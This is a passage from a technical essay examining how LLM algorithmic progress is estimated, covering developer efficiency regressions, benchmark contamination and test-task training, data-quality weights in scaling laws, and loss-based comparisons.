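For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the standard errors are nearly as large as the estimated effects, so the data can't show that these companies are more efficient than small developers. The estimates are largest and most precise for Nvidia and Microsoft, but both have trained small models with the help of larger ones, and the compute figures leave out the larger models' compute.

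Models from the same developer also differ a great deal. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile of the residuals gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, a test of competition maths, the ratio is 186. This spread is too large for a single number to describe a company's efficiency well.

### Compute at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. They broke down the scores of the best models in the first and last periods, Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and attributed 77% of the Llama score and 88% of the GPT-4.5 score to compute. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two models. More compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while the residual subtracted 1.3. GPT-4.5 was thus much less efficient than the equation predicts for an OpenAI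 model of its date.

That large negative residual may be due to an error in the compute figure. The study puts GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP, about 5,000 times the compute of Llama 2 70B, using an outside estimate that it describes as very uncertain. A comment on Scher's post mentions a figure of about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a twentieth as much. With the fitted slope unchanged, that figure would lower the contribution of compute from 2.9 to 1.9 and almost eliminate the residual. Compute would still explain about three-quarters of the rise.

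To check that such estimates weren't driving the result, the team repeated the analysis without them. DeepSeek-V3 then became the best model in the last period, with a compute figure of 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the 6ND rule gives with total instead of active parameters. The correct figure is about 10^24.5. With it, compute would account for about 0.5 of the 1.8 log-odds rise in score, instead of 1.5. The check therefore gives little support to the claim that compute dominates at the frontier. The same mistake would make DeepSeek look less efficient than it is, which may be why its factor of 2.3 is the lowest of the ten.

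Below the frontier, the study finds that efficiency matters much more. The least compute that any of the main developers used to reach an adjusted score of 15% fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress contributed 0.7 log-odds to this, and the change of company contributed 0.8. But the 0.8 is Nvidia's effect minus Google's, and Minitron benefited from a larger teacher model, so some of this gain comes from compute that wasn't counted.

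### Why a developer effect cannot separate data from method

Suppose a developer's efficiency is the sum of a part m from its methods and a part d from its data. The regression estimates only m + d, because adding any amount to m and subtracting it from d leaves every predicted score the same. More models from the same developer wouldn't help, because each one combines that developer's methods with its own corpus. To tell the two apart, someone would have to train a model on one developer's corpus using another developer's methods.

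The same sum also includes teacher models and training aimed at the benchmark. Mertens and colleagues list high-quality datasets, teacher models and fine-tuning strategies among the possible ingredients of "secret sauce". If a company improves its corpus between releases, the gain goes into the residual, because the developer effect is fixed over the whole period. If all companies improve their corpora at the same pace, the gain goes into the period effect and looks like shared technical progress.

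Most of the models in the comparison group come from a public leaderboard, and many are fine-tuned versions of the same base models. The study gives each fine-tuned model the token count of its base model, so a small developer's version of a Meta model can count towards the efficiency of small developers. The small developers' average may therefore partly reflect large companies' data and methods, which would make the large companies' advantages look smaller than they are.

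Developer and period effects remove confounding from lasting differences between companies and from changes that affect all of them at once, but Whitfill's problem remains within each company. A developer may save its best text for its largest run, or may put most of its effort into small models that are cheap to serve. In his terms, q then describes how quality varies with compute among models from the same developer and period. The 41-fold spread is wide enough to allow such a pattern, and the regression can't detect it because the fitting procedure always produces residuals that are uncorrelated with compute.

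The study's own subsamples show how sensitive the results are to the slope:

| Sample | Models | Slope per tenfold compute | Implied shared progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5-fold |
| Main developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2-fold |
| Main developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7-fold |
| Main developers, larger models | 61 | 0.47 | 51-fold |

The period effects behind the 2.2-fold and 1.7-fold figures are not significantly different from zero. The estimate for the larger models is high partly because their slope is less than half that of the smaller models. Either the returns to compute change with scale, or some unobserved difference in quality is biasing the estimated slope.

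### The published rates

The table shows the factor by which the compute needed to reach the same capability falls in a year. Most published estimates still fall within about a factor of ten of each other.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, image classification | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), calendar trend | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Mertens and colleagues, period effects | about 3.5 | about 2.2 to 5.5 (95%, from the error in the period effect alone) |
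| Ho and colleagues (2025), Llama slopes | 6 | 1 to 50 (across families) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), regression on compute and date | 20 | 7 to 40 (95%) |
| Scher, fixed scores | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted mean) | 2 to 200 (80%, around his overall guess of 20) |

Epoch AI later recalculated the interval for the 2024 study with updated data and got 1.5 to 64, with the same central estimate. Its essay also lists a factor of 3 from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), with an interval of 2 to 40. After allowing for post-training, the essay's author puts his best guess at 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

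*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources with halving times of six to eight months: the 2024 study, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a rate of threefold a year from *The Price of Progress*. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since one is a guess and another infers efficiency from the prices users pay.

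The 95% intervals also understate the real uncertainty. They account for the chance that a different sample of models would have given a different rate, but not for the chance that data quality systematically rises or falls with compute, because a larger sample with the same pattern would have the same bias.

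## Training aimed at the benchmark

Most of the published rates are based on benchmark scores, which a developer can easily raise by preparing a model for the benchmark. If developers prepare their models more thoroughly each year, the higher scores look like rising software efficiency.

Training can prepare a model for a benchmark in two ways. In contamination, the test questions get into the training corpus, often by accident, because the corpus comes from the web and people have posted the benchmark there. A contaminated model can recall answers that it couldn't have worked out. In test-task training, the model is trained on different questions that involve the same kind of task. A developer may add exercises to the corpus, rewrite documents as questions and answers, or pick the mixture of sources that gives the best benchmark scores. This is legitimate and may make the model more useful,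 but some models get more of this training than others.

### How preparation passes for efficiency

In the earlier worked example, system A lost its whole advantage over system B if nine of its 60 points came from practice on material like the benchmark. Leaked questions can add the same nine points. Suppose A could solve only 51% of the questions without having seen them, but its corpus contained 18% of them, a mix of easy and hard. A then answers that 18% from memory and solves 51% of the other 82%, for a total of about 60%. In both cases, the extra text adds almost nothing to A's training compute.

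A developer can also aim a corpus at a benchmark without writing any exercises. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks documents by their similarity to a benchmark's training examples and keeps the closest. In experiments with more than 500 models, trained with 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, this gave a compute-equivalent gain of 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline, an already filtered corpus, and 4.7 over unfiltered text. An outsider who knew only the scores and the FLOP would conclude that the developer had a training method about twice as efficient. Some of the gain may be general, because a corpus aimed at a varied set of other benchmarks still matched or beat the baselines, so there is no sharp line between a better corpus and one that suits the test.

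### Older and newer models at equal compute

The most thorough attempt to measure the effect comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They tested 56 open base models (models without later fine-tuning) of 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those from before and after November 2023. Around then, technical reports began to describe practices that could amount to training on the test task. For example, the developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo put instruction data into the main training run, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures partly by benchmark results.

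For each benchmark, the team fitted

accuracy = r + a × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new + error

Here r is the score from guessing, C is training compute estimated with the 6ND rule, c is the point on the log scale where scores start to rise above guessing, and a is the slope above that point. The variable "new" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

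On MMLU the lead was 7.3 percentage points. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it was 19.1 points. At the slope assumed in the worked example, going from 50% to 57.3% is equivalent to using 2.3 times the compute, and going from 40% to 59.1% is equivalent to using about nine times.

The team then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. Each model went through each set three times. Even the larger set added at most 0.2% to the number of tokens a model had processed. Afterwards the two groups differed by about half a point on each benchmark, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The older models had gained far more from the fine-tuning, and several rose from chance level to well above it.

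Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training aimed at the benchmark to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and the organisers responded by letting everyone train at altitude.

### Was it really practice?

Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so the team tested whether training aimed at the benchmark could produce the gap by itself. They gave copies of the older models above a certain size one round of this training and compared them with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. Training both the copies and the originals further cut the difference to 0.6 points. Training aimed at the benchmark can therefore create a gap about as large as the one between newer and older models, and giving both sets more of it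 can largely remove that gap.

Another experiment changed the format of the questions. In the usual versions of HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to Chollet's puzzles), the model isn't shown a list of options. The tester checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Newer models had no significant lead in this format, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the team rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. Removing the list of options from MMLU almost eliminated their lead there.

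This is good evidence that leaked questions were not the main cause, since a model that had memorised the answers should have had an advantage in both formats. It also suggests that the newer models had become better at picking a letter from a list but did not know much more than the older ones at equal compute.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before practice (points) | Size of gap after practice (points) |
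|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU, 36 chat models | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| GSM8K, 36 chat models | 15.4 | 2.7 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The adjustment worked badly on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5, where significant gaps remained. One reason may be that the practice didn't match the tests. Most practice questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When the team cut MMLU-Pro's questions to four options, practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. A gap that remains after the adjustment may therefore reflect a real advantage or just unsuitable practice material.

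Practice also changed comparisons between developers. Before practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked much more efficient than Meta's Llama 2 and the Pythia research models, which scored no better than guessing. After practice, all three families followed nearly the same line. Mertens and colleagues' estimates of developer effects may include such differences, because their regression used unadjusted scores.

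Progress over time also shrank. The team measured how far newer models raised the best score at each level of compute. After practice, that improvement was about one-sixth as large on MMLU and about one-fifth as large on GSM8K.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

On some benchmarks, models score no better than guessing until training compute passes a certain level, and then improve quickly. Researchers call this emergence. It worries forecasters because they can't use a small model's score to predict how a larger one will perform. It also makes comparisons at equal compute less useful, because two models below the threshold get the same score even if one is better.

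Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models at several stages of practice. The table gives the compute at which MMLU scores began to rise and the share of the variation in scores that a straight line in log compute explains.

| Practice examples | Scores begin to rise at | Share explained by log compute |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 80% |
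| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 95% |

Training on 64,000 examples lowered the threshold 23-fold. On GSM8K, 320,000 examples lowered it 17-fold. Much of the sudden improvement on MMLU therefore came from models learning to handle the format. All-or-nothing scoring, a popular alternative explanation, can't account for the jump alone. It hides gradual gains in the probability of the right answer, but the team found that MMLU scores still rose sharply under a measure that gives credit for those gains.

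Forecasters could therefore fine-tune small models on a task before testing them. This may reveal an ability that would otherwise seem to appear without warning at a larger scale.

### Does the adjustment remove real advantages?

Models with more compute still did better after practice, so the adjustment didn't remove all the differences between models. The fitted equation explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores, up from 94%. To guard against settings that happened to favour older models, the team chose the best learning rate (the size of each update in training) for each newer model and left the older models' rates alone. The gap on MMLU stayed at half a point.

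But 600,000 maths problems may teach a model both maths and the format of a maths test. Suppose one developer's models reason better because their training corpus contains more worked solutions. Fine-tuning every model on worked solutions would give its rivals much of the same skill. The advantage would then disappear from the adjusted scores, although someone using the models as released would still notice it. The adjusted score measures what a model can do after a standard course of training, which is what a buyer who plans to fine-tune the model needs to know. The objection is weaker for MMLU, because few people need a model that is good at answering multiple-choice questions.

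The estimates do not rule out real progress. A separate causal analysis estimated that practice left 0.0 points of the newer models' lead on GSM8K unexplained, with a standard error of 3.2 points. This is compatible with a true advantage of up to about six points, which at the slope used above would match the gain from about doubling the compute. On MMLU the standard error was only 0.9 points.

Equal scores at equal compute can hide progress too, because developers of newer models often chose a less efficient balance of parameters and tokens. Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B used similar amounts of compute, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that they perform about equally well. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that the 8-billion-parameter model should be clearly worse, with a loss 0.20 above the floor, compared with 0.15 for the larger model. Even with an efficient balance, closing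 that gap would take about six times the compute. This figure is rough because the formula comes from another corpus and predicts loss instead of test scores. Still, something other than practice probably made the newer model better than its balance would suggest, and a comparison at equal compute doesn't show that improvement.

### Cost and access

The adjustment requires fine-tuning every model in the comparison. All the models in the study had public weights. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a service, but the study didn't use these services, and an outsider can't check that two companies give their models the same amount of training.

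Fine-tuning also requires a lot of compute from a tester, though little compared with the original training. Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on H100 chips, while running the tests took about 400. In the first version of the paper, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) warned that suitable practice material may not exist for many tasks, and that a developer's private practice data would be hard to correct for. If a company has paid experts to write thousands of exercises, no outsider can give its rivals' models the same preparation.

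### Reasoning models and agents

The newest model in the study dates from mid-2024, before reasoning models, which are harder to adjust because the result depends heavily on the practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned the same small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset, a difference that could easily reverse a ranking.

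Wang and Heckel propose a two-stage reinforcement learning method that needs no training set. The first stage trains the model on a single problem with a known answer, to teach it the format. In the second stage, the model attempts each of the benchmark's own questions many times, and training rewards whichever answer it gives most often. The model never sees the correct answers to these questions. Using a different initial problem changed the MATH500 score by less than one point.

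They applied this adjustment to the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions that various teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the teams' reported scores, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After the adjustment, the average lead nearly vanished, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned versions. Llama models showed a similar pattern.

Training on the test's own questions could raise scores through memorisation, so the researchers also trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were almost the same. This rules out memorisation as the explanation, but both halves contain the same kind of problem, so the models may still have become better at competition maths in general.

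Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity rather than better reasoning. But their adjustment is itself reinforcement learning on maths problems, much like the training that produced several of the fine-tuned versions. An equally good explanation is that this training does improve reasoning on such problems, and that the base model can get most of the benefit quickly. Under either explanation, the fine-tuning teams' recipes are less special than their reported scores make them look.

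One version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, stayed ahead of the base model even after all the models had been trained for the benchmark. The adjustment can therefore leave some advantages intact. However, DeepSeek-R1-Distill had learned from the outputs of a much stronger teacher model, so its advantage partly reflects the teacher's compute, which the comparison does not count.

There is also some evidence that adjusted scores are more consistent. Two maths benchmarks should rank models in roughly the same order, but the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA disagreed widely until Wang and Heckel applied their method. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt had found the same effect with ordinary fine-tuning.

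Neither adjustment study tested agents, which use tools to work through long tasks. Majority voting is hard to apply to agents because it relies on short answers that a program can compare, and an agent may edit ten files or make a hundred moves in a game. Fair practice would require many realistic tasks with automatic checks, and the tester would have to choose a harness. A model whose developer had already trained it in that harness would start with an advantage.

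### New questions, familiar subjects

The other remedy is to write new questions, or to use events that happened after the models' release. This reliably removes leaked items for as long as the test stays new, but it doesn't make the models equally practised. The organisers of a public leaderboard chose GPQA and MuSR partly because access to GPQA is restricted and MuSR was recent, so models were unlikely to have seen the questions. Newer models still led on both at equal compute, and ordinary practice on multiple-choice questions removed the lead.

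*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) examines the problem in models that forecast time series, such as temperatures or electricity use. Some of these models are pretrained on large collections of series, much as language models are pretrained on text. The test period began on 1 January 2026, after every model had been released, so no model could have seen the outcomes. The test covered thirteen forecasting methods and seven groups of series.

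Pretrained models won clearly in five groups. A simple classical method ranked first on electricity, and on exchange rates no method was detectably better than any other. The largest gain was on weekly page views of Wikipedia articles, where the best pretrained model's error was 28% lower than the best classical method's.

Page views also make up most of the training corpus of TimesFM, one of the pretrained families. The corpus ends in late 2023, but page views behave much the same way in 2026, so a model trained on years of them has already learned their typical patterns. To separate the effect of this training from the difficulty of the series, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models on each series. TimesFM models beat Chronos models, a rival family, by an average of 0.53 ranks on the 1,500 Wikipedia series but only 0.09 on the other 754.

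The researchers call this effect modest and describe it as an association, not a proven mechanism. It may have other causes, such as a design that suits series with sudden spikes. TimesFM's lead over its rivals also disappeared on monthly page views, although its corpus included monthly data. Familiarity specific to TimesFM can explain only a small part of the pretrained models' success. On daily page views, the best TimesFM model's error was 26% below the best classical method's, but the best Chronos model's was also 21% below.

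A better test would hold out whole subjects as well as dates, which requires developers to disclose what their corpora contain. The tester would still have to decide whether familiarity with a subject should count. Someone forecasting Wikipedia traffic should prefer the model most familiar with it, but a tester measuring how efficiently a method learns should discount that familiarity or find a subject that is equally new to every model.

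### Developers with different specialities

Developers also choose which abilities to train for, and benchmark scores show signs of this. Ho and colleagues placed 38 benchmarks on one scale, predicted each model's scores from a single capability number, and looked at where the predictions failed. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The researchers call this weak evidence that the two companies aim at different skills.

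They also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found that two components account for most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is roughly general capability. The second, which he named "Claudiness", is strong coding combined with weak vision and maths.

A model's speciality can reverse an efficiency ranking even without contamination. Claude models will look more efficient on a set of tests dominated by coding, and Gemini models on one dominated by images. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the problem, but the average still depends on which benchmarks are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in Ho and colleagues' method. They also suspect that their collection of benchmarks leans towards maths and reasoning.

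These deviations also do not reveal their cause. A model may beat its predicted coding score because it is better at programming, because it was trained on tasks like those in the benchmark, or because some test items leaked into its training data. Testing it on new coding tasks in an unfamiliar format would help distinguish these causes, since a model that is better at programming should keep most of its lead.

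## Adjusting for data quality in scaling laws

An analyst who could measure the quality of each developer's text could add it to the scaling law and compare systems after allowing for it. The simplest version multiplies the token count by a quality weight q:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(qD)^β

The weight q is 1 for a chosen reference corpus. A corpus with q = 2 gives the same loss as twice as many tokens from the reference corpus. The term ε in Whitfill's analysis of selection bias was the logarithm of such a weight, measured relative to the trend for the date, but it also included gains from better methods.

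### When quality multiplies compute

Let D′ stand for qD, the effective number of tokens. The loss depends only on N and D′. Since C = 6ND, the developer's budget can be written as

6 × N × D′ = qC

A developer with compute C and text of quality q therefore faces the same choice as one with compute qC and the reference corpus, and can reach the same lowest loss. So the compute-equivalent gain is exactly q, for any budget and any exponents.

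This holds only if the developer rebalances parameters and tokens. The best number of parameters rises by a factor of q^(β/(α+β)), and the best number of tokens falls by the same factor. With the corrected Chinchilla coefficients, doubling the quality calls for 1.4 times the parameters and 0.7 times the tokens. If Chinchilla's developers had found text twice as good and changed nothing else, the gain would have been a factor of about 1.9 instead of 2.

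The shortfall is much larger for small models with long training runs. For a model like Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives a data penalty of 0.03 and a size penalty of 0.17. Better text reduces only the data penalty. Doubling the text's quality would therefore help about as much as using 1.2 times the compute, if the extra compute went equally into parameters and tokens. The same improvement in text can look like a twofold gain in one company's models and a 1.2-fold gain in another's.

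### Why quality needs a reference corpus

Suppose an analyst has many training runs, all on one corpus. Then q is the same in every run, and the data term is

B/(qD)^β = (B/q^β)/D^β

The runs determine only the ratio B/q^β. At β = 0.3658, B = 2,085 with q = 1 predicts the same losses as B = 2,687 with q = 2, so more runs on that corpus could not distinguish them.

With a second corpus, the analyst can estimate a ratio. If the fits give B₁ for the reference corpus and B₂ for the other, then

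q = (B₁/B₂)^(1/β)

This assumes that both sets of runs share the same recipe, test text, floor E and exponent β. A better optimiser would also lower B₂, and the formula would count the gain as better text. If the exponents differ, the ratio changes with the number of tokens, so no single q exists. The power 1/β also magnifies errors, so a 10% error in B₂ becomes an error of about 30% in q.

### Damaging text on purpose

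Researchers can create a known difference in quality by damaging some of the data. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) took samples of 0.1, 1 and 10 billion tokens from C4, a web corpus, and replaced half the tokens with random ones in up to half of the documents. They defined Q as the undamaged share and fitted a data term of B/(D^β × Q^γ). In a similar experiment on English-to-German translation, they blanked out tokens instead.

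In the notation used here, q = Q^(γ/β).

| Test | β | γ | q | q with half the samples damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting C4 text | 0.396 | 0.401 | Q^1.01 | 0.50 |
| Same models, unfamiliar text | 0.391 | 0.337 | Q^0.86 | 0.55 |
| Translation | 0.250 | 0.173 | Q^0.69 | 0.62 |

Subramanyam and colleagues conclude from the low values of γ that models are robust to moderate damage, but γ describes the effect on loss, which responds weakly to any change in data, including its amount. The first row means that a corpus with half its documents damaged was equivalent to an undamaged corpus with half as many tokens, so the damaged documents contributed essentially nothing. The translation result is better evidence of robustness.

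Each task used a single model size, so the experiments can't show whether q depends on size. Random tokens are also a poor stand-in for the bad text on the web, which is mostly fluent but repetitive or uninformative.

### Diversity and synthetic text

Another approach computes quality from the text itself. Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data*, used two measures. Diversity is the size of the text after compression divided by its original size, since repetitive text compresses well. Syntheticity is high when a chat model, Llama 2 7B, finds the text easy to predict. Their weight is

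q = e^(c₁ × diversity + c₂ × syntheticity)

They trained models of 25 million to 1.5 billion parameters on random web text, selected web text and synthetic text, and fitted the constants to average accuracy on eight common-sense tests. The fit gave c₁ = −12.8 and c₂ = 0.64, so more diverse text was apparently worse.

The mixture of selected and synthetic text had lower diversity than the random sample (0.286 versus 0.378) and higher syntheticity (0.131 versus 0.027). With the fitted constants, a token of the mixture is worth 3.4 times as much as a token of the random sample. Lower diversity accounts for a factor of 3.2, and higher syntheticity for a factor of only 1.07.

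Low diversity probably isn't what made this text useful. Chang and colleagues selected text that resembled the eight tests, and they asked a larger model to turn documents into common-sense problems with answers. Both steps aim the training at the benchmark and make the text more uniform, so low diversity may simply have been a sign that the text resembled the tests. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports the opposite effect at larger scale. Models trained on synthetic text generated by varied methods kept improving through long training runs, while models trained on uniform synthetic text levelled off.

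The measure also gives odd results within a single source. Diversity was 0.463 for 90% of the random web text and 0.364 for all of it. The formula implies that adding the last tenth made the average token 3.6 times as valuable, which can't be right. The best version of the formula explained 45% of the variation in accuracy, even though its weight ignores the number of passes over the data, which ranged from about 48 for the smallest datasets to about 9.5 for the largest.

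### Repeated tokens

The Chinchilla formula assumes that a model sees each token once, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out. When good text is scarce, developers repeat it. Muennighoff and colleagues proposed the standard correction in 2023. In the form given by Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, U unique tokens seen r times are worth

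U × (1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁)))

fresh tokens. The first pass counts in full, each later pass adds less, and the total can never exceed U × (1 + r₁). According to Sedova and colleagues, the 2023 study found that four passes were nearly as good as fresh text, that useful gains continued to about 16, and that they ended at about 40. Setting r₁ to 15 roughly reproduces this. Four passes are then worth 3.7 passes of fresh text, 16 are worth 10.5, and 40 are worth 14.9.

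Repeated tokens use as much compute as fresh ones, so q falls as the run gets longer even though the text hasn't changed. The value of q also depends on the model's size. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that the gap in loss between a small and a large supply of unique text widens as models grow, whereas under the Chinchilla formula it would be the same for every model.

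How many times scarce text can usefully be repeated also depends on the text it is mixed with. Sedova and colleagues ran more than 2,000 training runs, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters, that mixed a scarce corpus with plentiful general text. In these mixtures, the best number of passes over the scarce text rose to 15 or 20, because the general text kept supplying new material. Their law gives scarce tokens a weight τ relative to general ones and applies the repetition formula only to the scarce part. The median waste in tokens from using this law to choose the mixture was 26%, compared with 88% for a law that ignored repetition.

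### Strict and loose filters

Repetition also means that the best corpus depends on the budget. Suppose a strict filter leaves 0.2 trillion tokens with q = 2, and a loose filter leaves 2 trillion with q = 1. With r₁ = 15, the effective tokens are:

| Tokens processed | Strict filter | Loose filter | Strict relative to loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 trillion | 0.4 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 2.0 |
| 2 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 2.0 trillion | 1.6 |
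| 4 trillion | 4.7 trillion | 3.9 trillion | 1.2 |
| 8 trillion | 6.0 trillion | 7.4 trillion | 0.8 |

An analyst who measured the strict corpus in small runs would give it a weight of 2 and recommend it for a large run, where it is the worse choice. According to Subramanyam and colleagues' summary, Goyal and colleagues argued in 2024 that the value of high-quality data depends on the compute budget, because reusing a small clean dataset brings diminishing returns.

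Sedova and colleagues observed the reversal in models of about 100 million parameters. They ranked web documents with a quality classifier and mixed different bands of the ranking with unfiltered text. Up to about 5 billion training tokens, documents between the 95th and 99th percentiles gave the lowest loss. After that, the wider band from the 90th to the 99th did better. By 30 billion tokens, the wider band had reached a loss of 2.33, while the top 1% alone, which contained 26 million tokens, had reached 2.80. When they made every band five times larger, the band from the 95th to the 99th stayed ahead of the wider one until about 14 billion tokens. This suggests that running out of text caused the reversal.

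### A law with a weight for each grade of text

The largest test of an explicit quality term comes from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, sorted web text into six grades with two quality classifiers and modelled training as the accumulation of information:

information = sum over grades of f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λR/log K))

For each grade, f is the value of a token, M is the number of unique tokens and R is the average number of passes. K is the total number of tokens processed. The parameter λ rises with model size, so a larger model learns most of what it can from a document in fewer passes. Loss falls as a power of information, with an exponent of 0.0441.

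The team assumed that f for each grade is a constant fraction of f for the grade above, and estimated that fraction at 0.40. At that rate, a token 60% to 80% of the way down the ranking is worth a fortieth as much as one in the top 5%.

Liu and colleagues fitted the law to 27 runs with models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Their "loss" is converted from accuracy on five benchmarks. The fitted law predicted this loss for new mixtures and larger models, up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens, with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum of 0.96%. These errors look small partly because the exponent is small, and they correspond to errors in information of about 3% on average and 24% at worst. Across 25 new mixtures at a single model size, the correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.76, which is good enough to discard bad mixtures but not to rank close ones.

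The law's recommended mixtures show how far the best choice moves. These are for a source of 500 billion tokens:

| Model | Tokens processed | From the top 5% | From the next 15% | From the next 20% | Passes over the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 300 billion | 76% | 23% | 1% | 9 |
| 1.2 billion | 1 trillion | 50% | 49% | 1% | 20 |
| 7 billion | 300 billion | 55% | 44% | 0.4% | 7 |
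| 7 billion | 1 trillion | 40% | 39% | 21% | 16 |

The predicted best mixture contains more ordinary text for larger models and for longer runs. The team tested one recommended mixture on a 2.5-billion-parameter model, and it beat the preset mixtures.

A law like this helps a developer choose a corpus. It is much less useful to an outsider comparing two companies, because the outsider would need both corpora and dozens of training runs with a common recipe.

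### Quality for what?

A weight also depends on the test. German web text is worth much more to a model tested on German than to one tested on English. The dependence is less obvious in the filtering experiment by Sedova and colleagues. They measured loss on the same examples used to train the quality classifier, so "high quality" meant resemblance to those examples. In the experiment with damaged C4 text, changing only the test text raised the estimated value of a half-damaged corpus from 0.50 to 0.55.

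The same problem affects any q fitted to benchmark scores. A corpus gets a higher weight if it contains exercises like those in the benchmark, and that weight would be wrong for another benchmark. Controlled experiments have measured large gains from newer corpora, but those gains are also specific to the tests used.

### Loss as a common yardstick

An analyst can also compare models by the loss they reached instead of correcting the inputs, because loss already reflects the number of parameters and tokens, the choice of text and the training method. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters with the same corpus, tokeniser and architecture, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same score, whatever their size and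 however many tokens they had seen. On four harder benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, every model scored no better than random guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Du and colleagues conclude that loss is a better measure of scale than parameters or compute.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in three sizes of OpenLLaMA, an open model family. Models with equal loss also did about equally well after fine-tuning on the test task, so loss predicts both how a model scores without fine-tuning and how much it gains from it.

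These results show that comparing models at equal loss corrects for an unusual balance between parameters and tokens, but not that it corrects for data quality, because the models compared were trained on the same corpus. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the corpus broke the link between low loss and good few-shot performance. They also warn that losses from different corpora are not directly comparable, so the threshold of 2.2 doesn't apply to a model with a different corpus or tokeniser.

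They suggest testing every model on the same public text and adjusting for the tokeniser. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 per token, with tokens that average four bytes, and another has a loss of 2.2, with tokens that average five. Their losses per byte are 0.50 and 0.44, so the second model predicts the text better. The calculation requires the probability each model assigns to every token, which companies with closed models rarely provide.

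A shared text will still favour the developer whose corpus resembles it most. Under the corrected formula, lowering the loss by 0.01 from Chinchilla's level takes about 45% more compute, so even a slight resemblance could reverse a close ranking.

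## Controlled experiments that hold data or method fixed

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Forecasters usually attribute to algorithms any AI progress that compute doesn't explain. Millidge would count data as a third category.

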